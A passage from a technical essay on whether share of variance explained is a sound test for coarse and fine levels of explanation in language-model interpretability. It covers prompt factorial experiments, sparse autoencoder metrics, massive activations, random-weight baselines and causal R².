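| Language, beyond the measured properties | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Noise | 6.3% | 13.8% |

"Some models are better than others" would be a good coarse-level explanation of results on understanding tasks but a poor one for reasoning tasks, where models have different strengths on different benchmarks. Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that a single score for multilingual reasoning is misleading.

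These percentages seem to be shares of the variance that remains after removing average differences between benchmarks and the effects of the measured properties. The paper calls them shares of total variance, but the rows add up to 100% without including either of those. The noise row also includes any three-way interaction between model, benchmark and language, because each combination has only one score.

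Fertility is a real example of slope variation. Its average effect on reasoning across models was too small to distinguish from zero, but differences in its effect between models accounted for 12.1% of the variance. A researcher who estimated only the average effect would have dismissed fertility as a factor.

Similarity to English was the strongest single predictor. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 6.5 more points of accuracy on understanding and 9.4 more on reasoning. Uppadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. For example, more training text in a language might improve both the internal representation and the accuracy, so changing the representation alone might not improve accuracy. With only seven models, the estimates of how models differ are also uncertain, and partial pooling strongly influences the model-specific effects of fertility.

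### Running every combination of prompt parts

If researchers write the prompts themselves, they can avoid much of this uncertainty. Take a prompt that lists two animals and then asks the AI model whether it prefers the number 5 or 7. The first animal is a cat or a dog, and the second is a rat or a pig. The researcher runs all four prompts and reads the log-odds of answering 5 from the model's output (these numbers are invented):

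| First animal | Second animal | x₁ | x₂ | Log-odds of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Rat | +1 | +1 | 4.5 |
| Cat | Pig | +1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Dog | Rat | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Dog | Pig | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |

With the options coded as +1 and −1, one formula reproduces all four values exactly:

log-odds = 1 + 2x₁ + 1x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂.

Each coefficient is the average of the log-odds after each is multiplied by the sign of the matching term. For x₁ this is (4.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 1.5) / 4 = 2. The last term is an interaction. A rat raises the log-odds by 3 when it follows a cat, but by only 1 when it follows a dog.

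Each term is +1 in half of the prompts and −1 in the other half, and the product of any two different terms also averages to zero. The variance is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant:

2² + 1² + 0.5² = 5.25.

The first animal accounts for 76.2% of the variance, the second for 19.0% and their interaction for 4.8%. Because the terms are uncorrelated, these shares don't depend on the order in which the terms are entered. With three slots there are eight prompts, and the formula has a constant, three single effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction.

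Mathematicians call this the Fourier expansion of a function with two-valued inputs. It is a special case of functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which also allows more than two options per slot. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) gives a formula for inputs with any number of categories, including cases where some combinations can't occur. The paper reports that single and pairwise effects are often enough to reconstruct the function.

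A full factorial design doubles in size with each two-option slot added, so ten slots need 1,024 prompts and 20 need about a million. The design also works best when researchers can read the log-odds directly. If they have to estimate the log-odds from sampled answers, random error spreads evenly over all the coefficients. With ten slots, 968 of the 1,023 coefficients belong to interactions of three or more parts, so about 95% of the error would look like such interactions.

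The number of parts in an interaction is also a poor guide to how complicated an explanation is. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, gave models prompts of the form "January to March is the same length of time as May to …", where the answer is July. If all three months vary independently, knowing any two leaves all 12 answers equally likely. For a model that always gets the task right, single months and pairs would therefore explain none of the variance in whether it answers "July", and the three-way interaction would explain all of it. The rule can be stated in one line, but a researcher who expected the coarse level to consist of single effects would miss it.

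Arora and colleagues applied functional ANOVA to the activations in several models. For each pair of months, they averaged the activations over all prompts containing that pair, then subtracted the overall average and the separate effect of each month. All three resulting pair components were neatly organised by the gap between the two months. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the component for the first two months around the middle layers sharply reduced accuracy, but removing either of the others had little effect. A component can evidently account for some of the variance in the activations, and have a clear structure, without the model using it to answer.

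### A high share from irrelevant cues

Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, ran the full version of the animal experiment. They used ten slots with two animals each, asked the model to choose 5 or 7, and measured all 1,024 prompts. They repeated this with 16 random selections of animals. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, the average results were:

| Order of interaction | Number of coefficients | Share of variance | Running total |
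|---|---|---|---|
| Single animals | 10 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Pairs | 45 | 9.5% | 96.8% |
| Three or more | 968 | 3.2% | 100% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, single animals and pairs together reached 95.2%. The pattern was similar with 12 and 14 slots, and when the slots held paraphrases of sentences instead of animals.

These shares come from squared coefficients, as in the two-animal example. The paper's displayed definition omits the square, but its algorithm includes it. Without the square, positive and negative coefficients would cancel and the shares would not add up to the variance.

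Boix-Adsera and Tessler also tested 16 models in 12 settings with more options per slot. The irrelevant material was a list of animals, a story with varying paraphrases, a story with varying typos or a block of technical metadata. It was followed by a question about numbers, about whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones, or about whether the model is conscious. There were too many combinations to run, so they measured 12,000 random prompts per setting and fitted an additive model, which has single effects and no interactions. On held-out prompts, the additive model explained a median of about 75% of the variance, with 90% of the results between 54% and 93%.

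Estimation error may partly explain why the median is lower than 87.3%. With 200 possible animals in each of ten positions, the additive model has about 2,000 coefficients to estimate, and each animal appears in a given position only about 60 times. The full factorial experiment measures the largest share that single effects can explain, whereas the held-out share is also reduced by errors in the fit.

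Numerically, the ten-slot result is close to an ideal case for the criterion. The coarse level accounts for most of the variance, and pairs account for three-quarters of the rest. But nobody can say why mentioning one animal should make a model prefer the number 5. The additive formula shows that many small influences on the model's answer roughly add up, but it doesn't explain the size or direction of any of them. Boix-Adsera and Tessler say they have no mechanistic explanation, and suggest that some cues may reflect weak associations that different models have all learned.

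An influence can be stable and predictable without having anything to do with the question, so testing the result under new wording wouldn't reveal the problem. Across 15 rewrites of the text around the animal list, the model's overall preference between 5 and 7 moved considerably, but the effects of the animals stayed almost the same.

The share is high partly because nothing relevant varies in these experiments. The question is the same in every prompt of a given setting, so only irrelevant cues can produce variance. Similarly, if a researcher held topic and wording fixed in the refusal example and varied only the small details, those details would explain 100% of the variance, compared with 2.4% on the full set of prompts. A researcher can guard against this by varying relevant and irrelevant parts of the prompt in the same experiment and reporting their shares separately.

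## Measuring levels inside the network

The behaviours in the previous sections were single numbers, such as the log-odds of refusing a prompt. But interpretability researchers often try to explain activations, each of which contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. The variance of an activation is the sum of the variances of these numbers, so the ones that vary most dominate the total, whether or not they have much effect on the rest of the network.

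Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers with variances of 99 and 1, and refusals depend entirely on the second number. An SAE that reproduces the first number perfectly and always outputs the mean of the second explains 99% of the variance in the activations but none of the variance in refusals. An SAE that does the reverse explains 1% of the variance in the activations and all of the variance in refusals.

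The shares also depend on arbitrary details of how a network stores information. If one layer multiplied the second number by 10 and the next layer divided it by 10 again, the model would behave exactly as before, but the second number's share of the variance would rise from 1% to about 50%. Accounting for most of the variance in activations is therefore not enough for a level to meet the criterion, which is about behaviour.

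### Variance explained and loss recovered

Papers on SAEs usually report two scores, variance explained and loss recovered. *Aligned Training* (2026), which tests a way of training more stable SAEs, reports both. Variance explained is one minus the FVU of the reconstructed activations. Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. A score of zero usually means the model predicts no better than it does with those activations set to zero.

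The scores can disagree because an error affects the loss only if it changes the model's predictions. An SAE whose errors lie in directions that don't affect later layers will do badly on variance and well on loss. The scores also have different zero points. An SAE that always returned the mean activation would explain 0% of the variance, but it would probably recover some of the loss, since replacing activations with zeros tends to disrupt a model more than replacing them with their mean.

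The choice of score can also affect how much better one design looks than another. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs with a fixed number of active features improved on earlier designs more in downstream loss than in squared error.

### A three-level split of hidden states

Researchers can also decompose activations without an SAE, by grouping them. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, did this for 14 language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using hidden states (activations) from near the end of each network:

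1. Collect the hidden states at all positions where the same token comes next, and average them.
2. Sort the tokens into ten categories by running a clustering algorithm on those averages. The resulting categories partly match parts of speech.
3. Apply the law of total variance, with the category as the coarse level and the token as the finer one.

The variance that remains is between occurrences of the same token in different contexts. Some of the results were:

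| Model | Category | Token within category | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 8.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.7% | 3.9% | 91.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 6.4% | 5.1% | 88.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 4.3% | 5.1% | 90.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 27.6% | 3.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 84.7% |

GPT-2 XL is an outlier whose category averages lie almost on a line. In the other 13 models, categories accounted for only 4–12% of the variance, and categories and tokens together for at most about 21%. The shares hardly changed when the number of distinct tokens in the analysis rose from about 500 to about 25,000. The claim that the hidden state depends on what kind of word comes next would therefore be a very poor coarse level of explanation.

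Abrahao argues that the large remainder is necessary for storing context and is therefore not noise. The paper proves that when a category has two tokens and the choice between them depends on context, the hidden states must vary by at least an amount proportional to the information the context provides. Some of the remainder presumably also comes from positions where the model predicted a different token from the one that came next.

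In all 16 combinations of model and grouping that Abrahao tested, the token averages were more spread out in categories where the choice of token depended more on context. Total variance, of which this spread is only a small part, showed no such relationship.

The split also changes during training. In the Pythia models, the category share peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps, fell to 5–7% by the middle of training, and then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes Abrahao followed. The models' loss improved throughout, so a simple category explanation would have scored best on an early checkpoint that was much worse at predicting text than later ones.

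An earlier version of the paper reported that its metric, which compared the variance within categories with the distance between them, improved 145-fold from the smallest Pythia model to the largest. But the metric divided a variance, which has units of squared length, by the fourth power of a distance, so doubling every length in a network would have cut it to a quarter without changing the arrangement of the categories. Larger models have longer activations, with 4,096 numbers in the largest Pythia model and 512 in the smallest, and Abrahao attributes a factor of 64 to this difference alone. With the standard, unitless version of the metric, the trend was flat or slightly reversed.

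The earlier version included a control that replaced the clusters with ordinary parts of speech and found the same trend, but the control used the same faulty metric. Abrahao withdrew the paper before review. Shares of variance are unitless, so they avoid this particular mistake.

### Dictionaries with coarse and fine levels

An SAE can also provide levels if a small dictionary gives the coarse account and a larger one adds detail. Training SAEs of several sizes separately doesn't achieve this, because the large dictionary usually doesn't contain the small one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". The corresponding feature in an SAE with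 1,000 features didn't respond to "Lily", which had its own feature.

This is called feature absorption, and it happens because training penalizes using many features. One "Lily" feature that also includes the direction for female words incurs a smaller penalty than two separate features. As a result, the general feature for female words does not activate on "Lily", and a researcher looking at it would not learn that the model treats "Lily" as a female name.

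A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, orders its features and trains several dictionaries at once. In the main experiment, on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the dictionaries consisted of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. Each had to reconstruct the activation using only its own features, and the training loss was the sum of the five squared errors. If an early feature failed to fire on "Lily" because a later feature covered it, the error of the small dictionaries would increase. The levels are also nested as the criterion requires, because setting the later features to zero leaves exactly the smaller dictionary.

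Bussmann and colleagues compared the result with BatchTopK, a standard design that fixes the average number of active features. With 40 features active per token, they found:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate, for features that detect a word's first letter | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

A researcher choosing between the designs by variance explained would pick the one with ten times the absorption. The designs differed less in loss than in variance explained, and with more features active, the model predicted text about equally well using either reconstruction.

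In a smaller Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 features, an average token activated 32 features, and 22 of them came from the coarse levels, which contain the first 2,304 features. At every level, though, a BatchTopK SAE of the same size explained more variance than the nested dictionary. The designer also chooses the number of levels, which affects the results. Three levels recovered more of the loss than five but had more absorption, while ten had slightly less absorption than five but recovered much less of the loss.

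#### Do the levels hold up?

Later evidence is mixed. Supporting evidence comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which trained a Matryoshka SAE on pictures of plants and animals from the iNaturalist dataset, with levels sized to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each feature, the paper measured how closely related the species were in the 16 images that activated it most. Features at finer levels tended to respond to more closely related species.

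In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested six SAE designs on activations from three image encoders. They linked a "parent" feature to a "child" when the parent was usually active whenever the child was, then checked, among other things, whether the child was really more specific. Most designs produced only two levels. SAEs with nested dictionary sizes, as in Bussmann and colleagues' design, scored close to random on specificity, and a standard SAE with no built-in levels did better.

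A different Matryoshka design, which nests the number of active features instead of the size of the dictionary, produced deeper hierarchies, but only the top two levels differed clearly in specificity. One hierarchy sensibly divided birds into types but included angels among them. Another put swimming pools and billiards tables under a single "pool" feature, probably because the image encoder had learned from captions.

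Grandien and colleagues also found a milder kind of absorption, in which the parent feature stays active but weakens as the child feature strengthens. Matryoshka training reduced ordinary absorption but not this milder kind. If a coarse feature's strength depends on which fine features are active, the coarse level isn't a stable summary to which the finer level only adds detail.

The iNaturalist result and Grandien and colleagues' result can both be right, because features at finer levels may be more specific on average even if individual parent–child pairs are in no particular order. Species also form an unusually clear hierarchy, and neither study tested a language model's text activations. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), knowing a feature's level doesn't reveal its parent, because earlier hierarchical designs, including Matryoshka, learn features independently and don't indicate which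 go together.

There is also a theoretical gap. *HiPACE* (2026) shows that in the extreme case where the smallest dictionary has one feature, that feature matches the general concept only under an extra assumption, such as suitable centring of the data. According to *SAE++* (2026), an early direction that helps reconstruction but has no useful meaning causes errors at every later level, because all the levels share it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same features will appear in another training run.

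### When one direction holds most of the variance

Language models often contain a direction like the one *SAE++* warns about. Early layers write extremely large values, called massive activations, into a few entries of the activation vectors at a few positions in the text. Attention heads direct attention to these positions, called "sinks", when nothing else in the text is relevant. The values can be nearly the same whatever the text is about, but they are so large that most of the variance in the activations lies along a single direction, the first principal component.

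The weighted-average formula that Delisle and Tan use for the FVU follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The squared reconstruction error is the sum of a squared part along the main direction and a squared part at right angles to it, and the same is true of the activation's squared distance from the mean. Let E₁ and E₂ be the average squared errors along the direction and outside it, and V₁ and V₂ the corresponding variances. Then

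FVU = (E₁ + E₂) / (V₁ + V₂) = w(E₁ / V₁) + (1 − w)(E₂ / V₂),

where w = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂) is the direction's share of the variance.

In the middle of GPT-2, w is 97%. The SAEs reproduced the main direction almost perfectly but left about 14% of the remaining variance unexplained, so

FVU = 0.97 × 0 + 0.03 × 0.14 = 0.0042,

and the reported variance explained was 99.6%. The score could hardly have been low:

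| Share of the other variance explained | Reported variance explained |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97.0% |
| 50% | 98.5% |
| 86% (the actual SAEs) | 99.6% |
| 100% | 100% |

In Qwen-2.5-7B, where w is about 99.9%, the same arithmetic turns an FVU of 33% outside the direction into a reported 99.96%.

If researchers applied the criterion to activations, a coarse level consisting of this direction alone would easily satisfy it. That level would account for 97% of the variance in GPT-2 but explain almost nothing about how the model processes the content of the text. The direction matters to the attention mechanism, and removing the weights that create massive activations can badly damage a model, but that doesn't make it a good summary of the rest of the activation.

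The main direction also distorts the ranking of features. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 27 of 50 features chosen at random. An SAE can build the main direction from many sets of partly aligned features whose other components cancel, and each training run finds a different set. Setting one of these features to zero breaks the cancellation, which makes the feature look important.

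The size of the problem varies a lot. The main direction accounts for 70% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B but only 11% in the final layer of Pythia 1.4B. Excluding the first position in the text lowers this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Many published SAEs avoid most of the inflation because their developers rescaled the activations or removed extreme ones. In OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, for example, the FVU outside the main direction is only 1.03 times the total FVU when both use rescaled activations. For the same dictionary, the ratio is 10.9 in the original units.

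#### Repairs for massive activations

The simplest remedy is to report the FVU outside the main direction next to the total. Delisle and Tan also tried three ways of getting more stable features:

- Bypass the direction, by subtracting it from the activations, training the SAE on what is left, and adding it back before the model continues.
- Keep the existing SAE but leave features that partly align with the direction out of the ranking.
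- Penalise large feature activations during training, which favours a single aligned feature over many partly aligned ones.

In the affected models, bypassing raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the error outside the main direction in every model, by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the others. Leaving features out of the ranking made the top 50 about as stable as bypassing did, without any retraining. The penalty raised GPT-2's share of recurring features from 6.4% to 94.9% and barely changed reconstruction.

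These are good fixes for a specific problem, but much of the instability has other causes. Only 44–68% of features across the whole dictionary recurred, even after the researchers separated out the main direction.

### Scores from random baselines

SAEs can also get a high score with the wrong features when there are no massive activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs with the correct number of features and the correct average number active.

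When some directions appeared much more often than others, as seems to happen in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, even though one recovered far more of the true directions than the rest. TopK, which activates the same number of features every time, recovered 43% of them. The other three, including the Matryoshka design, recovered only 7–9%.

The features that the SAEs recovered were almost all common ones. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 8% of directions supply roughly 55% of the activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance by learning those and approximating the rest. Frequency is only part of the explanation, because when every direction was equally common, the same three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions (BatchTopK found three of the 3,200). With so many directions crowded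 into 100 dimensions, many combinations of wrong directions add up to nearly the right total.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained partly random SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In one of their comparisons, with 160 features active, the variance explained was:

| SAE | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% |
| Directions kept close to random starting values | 79% |
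| Random rules for when features activate | 60% |
| Completely random directions | 58% |

The baselines also came close to trained SAEs on other tests. They scored 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for how well short descriptions predicted when features would activate, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

The 79% is weaker evidence against variance explained than it looks, because directions counted as "close to random" if they had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting direction, which allows training to determine up to 36% of a direction's squared length. Variance explained does detect learning, since trained directions score 27 percentage points higher than completely random ones, but its baseline is higher than people assume. If completely random directions count as zero, the trained SAE's score falls from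 85% to (85 − 58) / (100 − 58), or 64%. If nearly random directions count as zero, it falls to 29%.

More training data can improve the features after the reconstruction has almost stopped improving. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, the loss recovered was close to the reference. But for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference at 5 million tokens, rising to 29% at 50 million. A researcher who stopped training when the reconstruction score levelled off would have features that more data would replace.

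#### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They deliberately used a standard analysis that tests thousands of locations without correcting for the number of tests. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has the same problem. They gave 300 film reviews to a language model with random weights and found that several principal components of its activations correlated significantly with whether the reviews were positive. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted this better than chance.

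Their remedy is to run the same analysis on copies of the network with randomised weights and accept a finding only if the trained network's score stands out from the copies' scores. For a series of levels, every increment would also have to be calculated on the random copies. When Méloux and colleagues applied such a test to classifiers of this kind, it removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

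Different random baselines test different things:

| What is random | What a similar score would suggest |
|---|---|
| The network's weights | The score doesn't depend on what the network learned |
| The SAE's directions | The score doesn't depend on the directions that the SAE learned |
| The activations, with the same variances and correlations | The score reflects the overall shape of the data, not distinct groups |

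Abrahao used the last of these to check the ten categories. Clustering the tokens reduced the variance within groups by a factor of 703–865 compared with shuffled groups. Random points with the same variances and correlations gave factors of 458–769, because clustering algorithms find groups in almost any elongated cloud of points. A large factor alone is therefore not strong evidence of real categories. The factors for the tokens were less than twice those for the random points, although this is a strict comparison, because real categories would affect the correlations that the random points copy.

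Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". Several incompatible explanations can pass this test, because the data often don't determine a unique one. Passing can show that a level's share of the variance reflects something the network learned, but not that the level correctly describes what it learned.

### Simple features take up more variance

A feature's share of the variance can be misleading even when the network has learned the feature and uses it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about its input. One question was easy, because a weighted sum of the inputs gave the answer, and the other required a complicated nonlinear calculation. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new data. In the layer just before the output, the answer to the easy question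 accounted for over 50% of the variance, and the answer to the hard one for only about 5%.

The output layer can use both answers equally well, because a tenfold difference in variance is only about a 3.2-fold difference in distance, and larger weights can compensate for that. If a researcher scored explanations on the network's outputs, and each answer was "yes" half the time, the two questions would each account for half of the variance. If the researcher scored them on activations instead, only the easy question would pass as a coarse level, and the hard one would look like a minor detail.

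Easy features take up more variance partly because networks learn them first, and whatever a network learns first tends to take up more variance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that training a network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. Another reason is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on, through different intermediate steps. A network that mixes these methods spreads the feature over many directions, each with little variance.

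The 2024 paper also reports that a simple classifier could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. So the feature with the largest share was also the one that a researcher using a dead salmon test would be least likely to attribute to training.

The bias also affects estimates of the ceiling, which is the most that a model could explain. Neuroscientists sometimes estimate it by measuring how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. Lampinen and colleagues warn that two systems may compute the same hard feature in incompatible ways, so the activity that one fails to predict in the other isn't necessarily noise. In their experiments, networks trained only on hard questions resembled one another less than they resembled a network trained on easy questions, even though that network couldn't answer the hard ones. Repeated measurements of a single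 network avoid this problem because any differences between them are noise.

These were small networks with artificial tasks, but the researchers found similar biases in other architectures, including transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

### Reconstruction as a necessary condition

The usual defence of variance explained is that a good explanation needs a high score but also needs more than that. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, calls the trade-off between reconstruction and the number of active features "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluation, and adds tests of what the features can do. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

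There is good evidence that the missing variance usually matters. Gao and colleagues found that the squared error and the damage to the model's predictions followed a smooth power law as they varied the dictionary size with the number of active features fixed. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the errors of SAEs for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model into a part that a linear function of the activation could predict and a part that it couldn't. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the variance it restored, so the errors were not mostly harmless noise.

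An explanation of a single behaviour does not need a high score; only one that claims to explain the whole activation does. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, an explanation that covered only the hard question would account for about 5% of the variance in the activations but all of the variance in one of the network's two answers.

A more general fix is to change how much each direction counts. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, which would stop massive activations and easy features from dominating the score. Delisle and Tan tried a version of this on Qwen-2.5-7B. It cut the error outside the main direction by 39.4%, slightly more than bypassing did, but raised the total error to 2.4 times its usual value. Whitening also gives directions the model doesn't use as much weight as those it relies on.

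For the criterion, it would be better to weight directions by their effect on behaviour. A researcher with a Matryoshka SAE could replace a model's activations with the smallest dictionary's reconstruction, measure the log-odds of refusal on every prompt, and calculate how much of the variance in the original log-odds these values explain. Repeating this with each larger dictionary would show how much more variance each level explains. Bussmann and colleagues did something similar with next-token loss, and found that the nested dictionaries did worse than separate BatchTopK SAEs, but that the gap shrank as the dictionaries included more levels.

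## Testing whether the levels track causes

A level can predict a model's behaviour without describing what produces it. If people happen to write longer requests about dangerous topics, a rule based on length might predict refusals well even though the model ignores length. The rule would have a high explained share, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake. A less obvious problem is that when two causes interact, neither is responsible for a fixed share of the result.

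### Causes that interact

The geneticist Richard Lewontin, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), compared interacting causes to two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't determine who contributed more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick.

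Analysis of variance seems to avoid this by dividing up the differences between cases instead of a single outcome. But when causes interact, the division depends on how common each cause is. Suppose that a model refuses only if a request is both sensitive and bluntly worded, with these log-odds of refusal:

| | Polite | Blunt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless topic | −4 | −4 |
| Sensitive topic | −4 | +4 |

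If topic and wording vary independently, the shares of variance are:

| Sensitive prompts | Blunt prompts | Topic | Wording | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 90% | 81.8% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 50% | 9.1% | 81.8% | 9.1% |

The model follows the same rule in every row, but topic would pass as a coarse level only when 90% of the prompts are blunt. In the earlier refusal example, the mix of prompts changed topic's share but not its effect, which was always 3 units of log-odds. Here the mix changes the effect too. Switching from a harmless to a sensitive topic raises the average log-odds by 7.2 if 90% of the prompts are blunt, and by 0.8 if 10% are. Readers who want to calculate the shares for their own mix therefore need the log-odds for every combination, not just the average effects. Lewontin likewise wanted geneticists to study the "norm of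 reaction", a table of the outcomes for each combination of genotype and environment.

He also pointed out that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. The variance is 12 with the balanced prompts, but 16 if every request is blunt. A small interaction share also doesn't show that the effects add up. In two of the rows the interaction share is only 9.1%, although neither factor has an effect on its own.

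Lewontin was criticising the idea that a highly heritable trait must be hard to change. Similarly, if every prompt in a set were blunt, topic would explain 100% of the variance in refusals, even if politer wording would prevent all of them. He made one exception, for additive effects, where an analysis of variance measures something stable. Here, additivity would mean that topic shifts the log-odds of refusal by the same amount whatever the wording.

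### Shalizi's objection to "explained"

Cosma Shalizi objects to the word "explained" even when no factors interact. In *Of Variance Explained; or, Chronicles of Deaths Smoothed*, he fits a smooth curve to the number of deaths in Chicago on each day from 1987 to 2000. The date alone gives an R² of about a third, but it would be silly to say that the date explains the deaths. A model based on air pollution and temperature has an R² of 0.27, and adding the date raises it to 0.30. Under the criterion, the date would therefore be a level with an increment of three percentage points. R² can't show that pollution can kill people and dates can't. Shalizi would rather call R² the share of variance that the predictions retain.

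In his reply, *Of Variance Interpreted* (2012), Bob O'Hara defends the usual wording, "explains 55% of the variance". Researchers often use a convenient variable in place of the real cause, as when they measure part of a bird's leg to represent its body size. The date could similarly represent traffic, which is heavier on weekdays. O'Hara thinks people understand this and the wording rarely misleads anyone.

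That seems fair when the aim is to forecast a model's behaviour. It is less reassuring when the aim is to change it, because shortening a request won't prevent a refusal if length is merely correlated with dangerous topics.

### What randomised prompts establish

Researchers who write their own prompts can avoid the problem of the misleading length rule by choosing the topic, wording and length of each request independently at random, much as Järviniemi and colleagues did with their 12 factors. Length is then unrelated to topic except by chance, so any other difference in refusals between long and short requests is an effect of length. They can also send the same request in every wording that interests them, which makes Lewontin's table much easier to fill in for a language model than for people.

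Researchers can test which parts of a real prompt affect a model's behaviour by editing them. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour in real use and explains it by changing parts of the prompt. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of these experiments. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. For now, explanations of a network's internals may therefore add little to what a careful reader can infer about which parts of a prompt matter.

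Randomising the prompts still doesn't show which mechanism produces an effect. A model that refuses requests about explosives might be matching a list of dangerous words or estimating how much harm an answer could do. If the two mechanisms give the same log-odds on every prompt in the set, they have the same explained share, even though they could give different results on a history question that mentions a bomb. Changing the topic of a request also changes many words, so an apparent effect of topic could come from a single word. The animal lists that Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested have real, predictable effects that nobody can explain.

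### Causal R²

Sometimes researchers want to explain the variation in real traffic, where topic, wording and length are correlated. The economists Stratton and Thor (2026), in *The Explanatory Power of Causal Effects*, propose a causal R² for data of this kind:

1. Run an experiment that assigns the explanatory variable at random, and estimate its average effect on the outcome.
2. Build a model in which differences between predictions match those effects, and adjust its constant so that the average prediction is right.
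3. Calculate the R² of this model on ordinary, non-experimental data.

With one variable X and a straight-line relationship, the result is

causal R² = R² − (b − c)² × Var(X) / Var(Y),

where b is the slope in the ordinary data and c is the slope in the experiment.

One of their examples uses Project STAR, which randomly assigned over 10,000 schoolchildren in Tennessee to classes of different sizes. In similar schools outside the experiment, class size predicts 8% of the variation in reading scores but causally explains only 3%. The ordinary slope, b, is about five times the causal one, so four-fifths of b is error. The formula removes (4/5)², or 64%, of the 8% R², leaving 2.9%.

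Even the 3% comes mostly from a correlation. An effect one-fifth as large would alone produce one twenty-fifth of the variance, or about 0.3%. The rest arises because class size is correlated with other causes of good scores, and causal R² counts all of the overlap toward class size. The same thing happens with the refusal prompts in which topic and wording had a correlation of 0.5. Causal R² is 90.6% for topic and 30.2% for wording, which add up to more than 100%. Causal R² excludes variables that have no effect, but it can still count the same variance twice, so the levels would still need a fixed order.

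Causal R² is never higher than ordinary R², and the two are equal when the measured causes are independent of the unmeasured ones, as they are when prompts are fully randomised. Causal R² can be negative, for example if small classes help but schools reserve them for struggling pupils. Adding a variable can also lower it, so a level could have a negative increment even if every effect were estimated perfectly.

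Stratton and Thor apply the measure to water quality, test scores and blood pressure, but a similar measure might work for a model's internals. For example, a researcher could record the strength of one SAE feature and the log-odds of refusal on ordinary prompts, then set the feature to chosen values in separate runs and measure the effect on the log-odds. If the effect were half of that expected from the slope on ordinary prompts, the feature would keep 75% of its R². If there were no effect, the feature would score zero, however well it predicted refusals.

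A test of whether the levels track causes would need an experiment that covers every value the feature normally takes, unless the researcher assumes the feature's effect is linear. The experiment would also have to change the feature without disturbing anything else. Finally, the effects would have to be the same in ordinary runs, which is doubtful if the intervention puts the network in a state it never normally reaches.

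### Interchange interventions

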